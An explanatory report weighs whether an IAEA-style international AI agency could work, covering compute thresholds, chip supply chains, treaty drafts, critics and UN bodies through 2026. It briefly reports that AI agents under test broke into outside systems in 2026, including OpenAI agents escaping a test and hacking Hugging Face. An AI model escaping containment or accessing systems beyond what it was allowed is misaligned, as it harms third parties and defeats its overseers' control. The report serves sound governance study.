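# Could an international agency for AI work? Dispersed development, copyable model weights and the capacity to enforce

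## What an international AI agency would do, and what exists today

An international AI agency would be created by states to oversee the most capable AI systems, wherever companies or governments develop them. Company heads, UN officials and governments have called for one since 2023. Most of them would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. As of December 2026, no such agency exists for AI. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, but neither has power over developers.

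### The technology in brief

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a provider cannot recall weights that have left its control. This applies to both published and stolen weights.

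Training sets a model's weights. The developer's software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time) can use tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. A single query needs very little hardware by comparison, but serving millions of users needs a great deal.

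Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data and then by six, so 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments come to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute only roughly indicates a model's capability, but regulators like it because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can say exactly what the model will be able to do.

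AI chips are processors that carry out very many of these operations at once. They are expensive, sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so they are the only input to a frontier model that an outsider could hope to count.

### Four things an agency could do

Proposals differ mainly in how far the agency would intervene in the affairs of states and companies. Scientific advice is the least intrusive function. An advisory body collects published evidence, works out where researchers agree and reports to governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. It needs no access to anything secret, and governments do not have to act on its reports.

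An agency could also write common standards, such as how to test whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, what test result should stop a release, or which accidents a developer must report and to whom. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets similar rules for air travel. Both it and the climate panel were among the models for an international AI body proposed in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Standards mostly take effect through national law. A certifying agency would go slightly further and judge whether each country's regulator meets the common standard, but that regulator would still oversee the companies.

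Inspection is a much bigger step. Inspectors would enter data centres, count chips or test models, and compare their findings with what the state or company had declared. This is verification, which means checking whether someone is following the rules. It requires a legal right of entry and technical expertise, and it may expose commercial and military secrets to foreigners.

Licensing and sanctions would be the strongest powers an agency could have. A licensing agency could forbid training runs or releases without its permission, and an agency with sanctions could punish whoever went ahead anyway. The best-known attempt at international control on this scale, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946, proposing that an international organisation control the raw materials for nuclear fission and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The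 Soviet Union refused, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and reports that researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a caution.

The Carnegie Endowment classified the functions of AI governance differently and listed sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries as a separate function. This function is more an incentive for countries to join than an intrusion on them. The IAEA likewise promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as policing it, and a country with no frontier developer might want something similar from an AI agency before funding one.

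### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its checks, called safeguards, began as conditions in particular supply and project agreements. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that a country receiving nuclear material or technology accepted verification of what it had received. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, extended safeguards beyond these agreements. Under Article III, reproduced in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, every member state without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards so that the IAEA can verify that it is not diverting nuclear energy to weapons.

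A state first signs a legally binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. It then declares what material it has and where, and admits inspectors. Much like financial auditors, the inspectors compare their own measurements with the state's accounts to establish, as Nuclear Engineering International puts it, that the state's statements are both correct and complete. The statements are correct if the declared material is there in the declared amount, and complete if the state has left nothing out, which is harder to show. Between visits, seals and cameras record whether anyone has moved anything, and inspectors return to check the seals and collect the recordings. They also note inconsistencies, which the IAEA can follow up in its next plan for the country.

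The Board of Governors, a political body of 35 countries, judges whether a state has breached its agreement. If it finds a breach, the IAEA's Statute requires it to report the case to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2022). The Board did this with Iran in September 2026. The Statute gives the IAEA some measures of its own, but heavy penalties are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

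The Additional Protocol of 1997 is an agreement that a state can sign in addition to the basic one, and it mostly concerns whether the state's declarations are complete. A state that adopts it tells the IAEA about its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places and issues them visas that allow repeated entry for at least a year, so that it cannot delay a visit by processing visas slowly.

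The sequence of declaration, inspection, judgment and referral could in principle apply to anything inspectors can count. For AI, many of the researchers Hatz reviews choose advanced chips as the counterpart to nuclear material, since few suppliers make them and frontier training needs so many. Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart. Hatz also surveys critics of the analogy, who say that private companies do most AI development, that AI systems are digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the danger itself. Hatz grants these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would plainly fail for AI.

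Another difference is who gets inspected. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, have no such obligation. Frontier AI development takes place mainly in the United States and China, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement would lack full inspection rights in the two countries where it most needed them.

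### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023 through OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than any that existed then. The agency would have authority over every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries then impose it. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. This is the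 most intrusive of the proposals described here, because its measures range from safety standards to restrictions on release.

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. TRT World reported his caveat that only member states could create one. He also announced that he would set up an advisory board, which his own office had the power to do.

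By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single international AI body had faded because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult. It expected a regime complex instead, which is a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge.

Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems, revived the idea of an international AI agency. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal signed by leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also says UN member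 states should "explore" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, A News reported, but the appeal's wording commits its signatories to much less. "Enable verification" could mean a corps of international inspectors or, equally, a body that recognises tests carried out by national institutes. The appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November more than 30 countries backed it, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

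Requests later in the autumn were narrower. In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of security incidents, according to a Reuters report carried by Report.az (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). On 23 November, five weeks before the end of his term, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", but left open who would provide that oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

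### What the United Nations already has

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their mandates, which cover only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They assess existing research and produce one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also write short briefs on particular themes and consult outside experts informally. In September 2026, for instance, the panel described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's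 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel has no right to demand a company's records, so for such events it depends on what the company and any outsiders it gives access to choose to disclose.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and other interested parties, held for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Participants hear the panel's report and share experience, and two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are also to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their current terms.

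The panel gives scientific advice and the Dialogue is a forum where states might one day begin to agree on standards, but neither can enter a laboratory. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, complained in July 2026 that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a developer's work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, but they are national bodies that rely on voluntary agreements with the developers.

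### What "feasible" can mean

People who argue over whether an agency is feasible can easily talk past one another, because "feasible" covers three separate questions. The technical question is whether methods exist that would reveal a breach, such as a way to tell from a data centre's chips whether someone has trained a forbidden model. The institutional question is whether the agency could hire and pay enough competent people, protect the secrets they learn, and finish its work before the models in question are out of date. The political question is whether states would sign the agreement and keep honouring it when it went against their interests.

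A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The IAEA has the instruments and trained inspectors it needs for Iran, but in September 2026 it still lacked access to key nuclear facilities there, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). By contrast, most states accept the UN's scientific panel, but it has no power to check what a developer does. The General Assembly founded the panel without a vote and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

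Four obstacles recur in the debate, and they bear on these questions unevenly:

- Dispersion, the spread of frontier development over many organisations and countries, would multiply the places an agency had to watch, and Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy gave the difficulty of controlling that spread as his reason for doubting an IAEA for AI, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).
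- Copyable weights mean that a finished model can leave a monitored building as a file and run on other chips somewhere else.
- Expertise is scarce, since few people can examine a frontier model competently and the companies under inspection would be bidding for the same people.
- Geopolitical division sets the two leading powers against each other and at least one of them against the whole idea: Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

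## The case that an agency can work

Supporters of an agency do not deny that model weights are easy to copy or that rival governments distrust each other. Their argument is about hardware. Making a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, few companies can produce those chips, and governments could therefore decide who gets them and on what terms. Authors put this in different ways, but most versions rest on five claims:

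1. The most dangerous capabilities will appear first in models trained with very large amounts of compute.
2. Training runs of that size need many advanced chips working together.
3. Those chips come through a handful of suppliers.
4. Governments can therefore count the chips and check how their owners use them.
5. States will have good enough reasons to join.

An inspecting agency like the IAEA needs all five. A certifying agency could get by with weaker versions of some of them.

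### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Proposals link danger to compute because models trained with more compute and more data have so far performed better, a pattern known as scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals published since 2023, notes that this pattern was observed in past models and may not hold for future ones. Most of the proposals still use a compute threshold, because it only has to serve as a first filter. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a much worse mistake than flagging a harmless one above it, because the harmless model is only delayed by a closer look, while nobody examines the dangerous one.

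Better algorithms make that mistake more likely every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

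Some supporters answer that the agency should keep revising its threshold. One treaty proposal has it doing so once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months. Revisions only help while the agency can find all the machines that could cross the new threshold. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, so they would restrict research on algorithms too. They admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea.

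The claim about chip numbers is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Scher and colleagues count in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second under good conditions. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take sixteen chips about six years. A developer who wants to train such a model much faster needs far more chips, and a larger collection is harder to hide.

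### The chip supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips. A factory then uses light to print the circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, in Taiwan, has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculating. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

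The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two or three companies dominate that market. Manufacturers then package the processor and memory together, test the result and build it into servers. These figures, from Scher and colleagues, describe 2025 and suggest that monitoring should start with memory production and the fabrication of processors, then follow each chip until someone installs it in a declared data centre.

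*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear export controls, lists equipment with both civilian and military uses, and each item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip chain have only one to three manufacturers. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could run the controls. Belfield thinks a basic chip registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would not affect most of the electronics industry, since only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

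Chips also help a regulator because they go out of date. Enriched uranium stays usable, but a developer with three-year-old chips struggles to compete with one that has the latest. A country that stockpiles chips and leaves the agreement therefore cannot stay at the frontier for long. It has to keep buying, so suppliers can keep setting conditions.

China is the main difficulty. Belfield judged in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that China already had an emerging one that made some notable AI chips. To the extent that China can supply itself, outsiders can count its chips only if it lets them. The argument that chips can be tracked because they come from a few suppliers then depends on China's consent, which makes it much harder for supporters to rely on. Taiwan poses a legal problem too, because it is outside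 the NPT and many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, and could do the same for chips.

### Belfield's agency and the bargain over chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would build an agency on top of national regulation. Each country would first require its companies to give notice of frontier training runs, protect the weights against theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later, regulators might approve training runs in advance and decide whether a company could release the model. The 2023 executive order that introduced US reporting rules was in force when Belfield wrote, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, weakening part of the national regulation that the agency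 would depend on.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would write common safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and promote research and access to AI. He borrows this mix of roles from the IAEA. The agency would not try to stop frontier development. Poorer countries could get training, computing infrastructure and a say in which public projects to pursue.

He expects the agency to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would test new models and pool what they learned. Governments would turn the shared methods into standards at the international AI summits, and the new agency would compare companies' published promises with their conduct. Inspections of data centres would come last, and only at the largest sites. Inspectors might check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment, which would expose fewer trade secrets than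 a search of the whole site.

Belfield is relaxed about how long this might take, because the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. An AI agency may not have that much time. If the compute required for a given capability fell threefold every year for thirteen years, it would fall by a factor of 1.6 million. The trend probably won't continue that steadily, but even if the agency waited only half as long for its inspectors, its original thresholds could be useless by then.

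The agency's leverage would come from a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. It copies the part of the NPT that restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept safeguards. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record every sale. They would then audit the records at random and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip. Later chips might report their location or require regular permission to keep working.

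The bargain is meant to sustain itself. Importers would join to get chips. Supplier countries would have a reason to keep out any "compute haven" that attracted developers with lax rules, because it would undercut their own companies. Belfield concedes that the bargain would encourage smuggling and work on algorithms that need fewer chips. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might also resent a club that decided what they could own. He replies that American export controls already create these incentives without offering excluded countries a way back in.

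Critics had raised three objections to an IAEA for AI before Belfield wrote. One was that the leading powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replies that leading governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. For instance, a government can measure how much a particular model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, instead of arguing about models in general.

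Tests may settle less than he hopes. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

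Another objection was that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or put under seal. Belfield agrees that this is true of the finished model, but replies that training is different because it needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. He compares training to uranium enrichment, the stage at which nuclear inspectors can monitor a scarce input as it becomes dangerous. The comparison seems fair for training, but it offers no way to control the weights afterwards.

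Some critics called the IAEA itself a failure. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at agreeing standards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance, but he cites only one review. Scher and colleagues argue more carefully that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it would have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside the treaty and North Korea did so after leaving. Whether that is a good record depends on how many such failures the world can survive.

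Belfield expects his agency to include the United States and its allies but not China, citing general hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. An agency of allies would be much easier to found and could still set standards for most of the companies that buy from Nvidia, but it would have no inspectors in China.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow frontier development unless auditors found a model too dangerous. They insist on including both the United States and China, and the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

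The treaty would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would face compulsory audits. The paper gives no number and leaves the choice to national AI safety institutes. The proposals it reviews differ by a factor of up to ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP in one draft treaty to 10²⁵ in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, and the 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶.

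Above the threshold, developers would face three kinds of audit. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at agreed points during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could do the other two, checking whether the developer protected its weights against theft and whether it had sound procedures and a culture that took safety seriously. Private firms already do similar work in other dangerous industries. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one used, so that a developer could not avoid the audits by secretly renting chips.

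If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the member states would have to stop its development. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each government would enforce the pause on its own territory. Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international research laboratory, although several other proposals would let such a laboratory keep building models forbidden to everyone else.

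The wording does not settle who bears the burden of proof. In one sentence the developer must convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, development pauses if the institutes determine that it does. When tests are inconclusive, these rules give opposite results, so the treaty might stop almost everything above the threshold under the first rule and very little under the second. Inconclusive tests are likely. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science and quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

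Members would also have to trust the results of each other's institutes, because the most revealing tests require access that a government may grant only to its own. The United States would rely on Chinese testers to report a dangerous Chinese model, and China would rely on American testers in the same way. An inspecting agency with its own testers might solve this, but only if both countries gave them that access.

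### A draft agreement to stop large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, doubts that any auditor could make frontier development safe at present. Its technical governance team wrote the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to control it. They think this might take decades. The draft is a full legal text with commentary, and its limits on training are specific:

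| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is deliberately below the compute some developers had already used by 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The rule on further training deals with models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many had public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from running those models, but think it could stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

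For a training run in the monitored range, the state would submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to a technical body. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be present at the site, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take data or storage devices away. If a model showed worrying behaviour during training, the technical body could order a pause.

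The rules for chips are just as detailed. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a site, were joined by fast connections or worked together on a job, so an owner could not avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster among several rooms. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

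Companies could keep their chips. Most large data centres would stay where they are, but the owners of small clusters might have to move them to bigger sites and use them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites, and a state that suspects a breach could request a challenge inspection under the agreement.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would control the agency. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. To avoid the slowness of most treaties, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join partly to get AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. Scher and colleagues also propose sanctions if necessary and,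 as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project.

Requiring both powers to approve each training run would reassure each about the other. It would also let either government hold up a rival's harmless medical or industrial model, unless the technical body had already exempted that kind of work. The proposal allows such exemptions, but either power can veto them.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say that the agreement would make the United States lose its lead, risk exposing secrets and give governments powers that they could abuse. They believe that it would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that the political will did not exist. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips is easy for governments to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but that 1,000 is uncertain and anything below 100 may be quite difficult. The limit of 16 is well inside the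 difficult range.

### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much lighter design earlier. Its International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators, based on their enforcement as well as their written rules.

The proposed agency would follow the example of the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and action against money laundering. The last of these, the Financial Action Task Force, assesses countries' financial rules and publicly lists those that fall short. Trager and colleagues would back such a judgment with trade limits. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. A country that wanted to trade freely in AI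 would have to regulate it properly.

Sanctions often fail because imposing them is costly and each government would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues propose an ingenious solution. In the stronger version of their scheme, a state would have to write the trade limits into its own law before it could receive a certificate. The limits would then apply automatically, and states would have to organise themselves to avoid punishing an offender. It is hard to say how this would hold up against a major trading partner, since a legislature could repeal the law.

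The main attraction is that no foreign inspector has to enter a company. A government with frontier developers could design its own regulator to protect their secrets, and that regulator could respond quickly to a breach because it would already have authority in the country. The organisation could also start small. Trager, Kreps and Harack's shorter account of the scheme, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major players might agree on minimum standards first and use their trade policies to draw others in.

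This approach then depends on the national regulators. Each one needs people who can examine a frontier model and enough independence to stop a company that its own government may favour. Trager and colleagues recommend help for countries that are building this capacity, and the organisation could monitor companies directly for any state that asked. These measures would help a country with too few experts, but they would do little about a capable regulator that was lenient with a national champion. A certifier that saw only the regulator's work might not notice the leniency.

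The trade limits also require customs authorities to know which AI system contributed to a product, and they can rarely tell this from the product. The scheme excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues think that military agreements will take longer and that civilian rules could prepare the way for them. Until then, a government could remove a project from the scheme by putting it under military control.

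### What each design depends on

Belfield's proposed agency depends most on there being few chip suppliers, because it rewards countries with access to chips and punishes them by withholding it. The agency could survive some smuggling and a few countries refusing to join, but it would lose most of its power if a second supply chain, in China or elsewhere, began selling comparable chips to anyone.

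The conditional treaty relies on compute as a guide to how dangerous a model is. Its auditors examine only models above the compute threshold, so they would miss a dangerous model below it. The treaty also assumes that auditors can recognise danger in the models they do examine, and the hardware argument does not support that assumption.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues needs chip counting and checking to work almost perfectly. They say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so a record like the NPT's, with four countries acquiring nuclear weapons despite the treaty, would count as failure. They therefore set a very low limit on unmonitored clusters and require intrusive inspections, which make the agreement harder for states to accept.

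Certification depends the least on hardware, so it could work even if chips became common. But it also requires the most from states, because governments would have to want access to each other's markets enough to regulate their own companies honestly.

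## The case against an agency, and what its critics would build instead

Critics of an international agency make three claims that people often confuse. The first is that an agency is impossible, because nobody could control AI the way inspectors control uranium. The second is that it is the wrong instrument, because preparing for the technology's misuse protects people better than limiting who has it. The third is that an agency would be undesirable even if it worked, because of the power it would give to whoever ran it. Someone can hold all three, but evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a reliable way to count every AI chip in the world would answer critics who think an agency is impossible but alarm those who fear its power.

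### Is an agency impossible?

*The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) makes the technical objection. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published it a month after OpenAI's founders called for something like an IAEA. A nuclear weapon needs particular materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90 per cent, and a country that cannot get them cannot build the weapon, however good its scientists are. The materials also leave measurable traces, so inspectors on a routine visit can discover work that a state has hidden. AI, by contrast, is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and companies increasingly design it for the mass market. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style checks would not work for AI, especially as open-source AI spreads.

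They call the IAEA extraordinarily successful, apart from its failure in Iraq in the late 1980s, and attribute that success to what it inspects.

A policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague, PRCP (2024), adds a measurement problem. The IAEA organises its work around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, which is fixed at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The equivalent amount of compute would keep changing as algorithms improved. If uranium followed the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite for compute, the 25 kilograms would shrink to about 8 after one year and to less than 1 after three. Inspectors would have to look for smaller amounts in more places each year.

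Afina and Lewis grant that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, which largely supports Belfield's reply that an agency should control training instead. Their objection applies fully to finished models, but it applies to training only once training no longer requires a large, visible collection of chips. PRCP's point about measurement matters more here because it suggests that this could happen fairly soon.

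Afina and Lewis also argued that states accepted nuclear controls because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. That was fair in June 2023. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was far from a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

In October 2026, the Russian state broadcaster RT reported Vadim Kozyulin's doubts about controlling the technology's spread. They amount to a weaker claim, that an IAEA for AI is unlikely. "Spread" could mean that more organisations train frontier models, in which case an agency can hire more inspectors, at least up to a point. It could also mean that more people hold copies of a finished model. Extra inspectors don't help much with that, because nobody can recall the copies. His argument is much stronger if "spread" has this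 second meaning.

Politics could also make an agency impossible. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that international AI governance has failed because the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible", not because of a lack of foresight. It advised states and companies to prepare for a crisis caused by AI and plan how to use the aftermath to make progress.

Supporters can agree with almost all of this. If agreement is likely only after a crisis, someone should write the treaty beforehand, which is one use for the detailed draft by Scher and colleagues. The theory had a small test in the autumn of 2026, when the break-ins by AI agents led to the Norwegian and Finnish appeal but not to an institution. A bigger shock might achieve more, but it might also persuade each government to speed up its own programme.

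### What the head of the IAEA has said

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, is a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, so both sides have reason to quote him. In July 2026, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an interview with him and reported in the headline that he opposed global control of AI. His quoted words are narrower. He said he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. Algorithms, he said, were so complex that it was almost impossible to take in everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, and he asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to govern it.

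He then called for a practical approach based on some common criteria, and for working with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He rejects a single system presented as covering everything, but he accepts common rules. His Rosatom comparison is also compatible with an international body that deals directly with developers.

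Later that month he spoke more directly about an agency, in a debate between the candidates. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as saying that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult. He would prefer a collaborative platform where the participants define rules of behaviour without stifling innovation. His opinion deserves some weight, since he runs the organisation that most proposals copy. But his experience is with nuclear inspections, and judging whether AI development is too diffuse to inspect requires knowledge of the AI industry. He was also campaigning for a post that any permanent member of the Security Council can deny him, so he had reason to avoid proposing inspections of their companies.

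AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), a September headline that could easily be mistaken for a change of mind, reports an interview with Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the interview, identifies her as the candidate. She said that giving up nuclear weapons and regulating AI were now humanity's most important tasks, and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement. In her quoted remarks, she mentions neither inspectors nor an agency.

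After the Security Council's tenth informal poll, neither Grossi nor A-Baki looked likely to succeed Guterres. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reports that Grossi had seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members. A-Baki was well behind.

### Is it the wrong instrument?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that arrive over decades because people and organisations change their habits slowly. They call policies that limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation", and their main objection is that such policies are brittle. These policies protect people only until someone leaks a model or a developer outside the agreement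 catches up, and then everyone faces a capability they had assumed would stay restricted.

Restrictions can also create new weaknesses. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on those companies' models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model.

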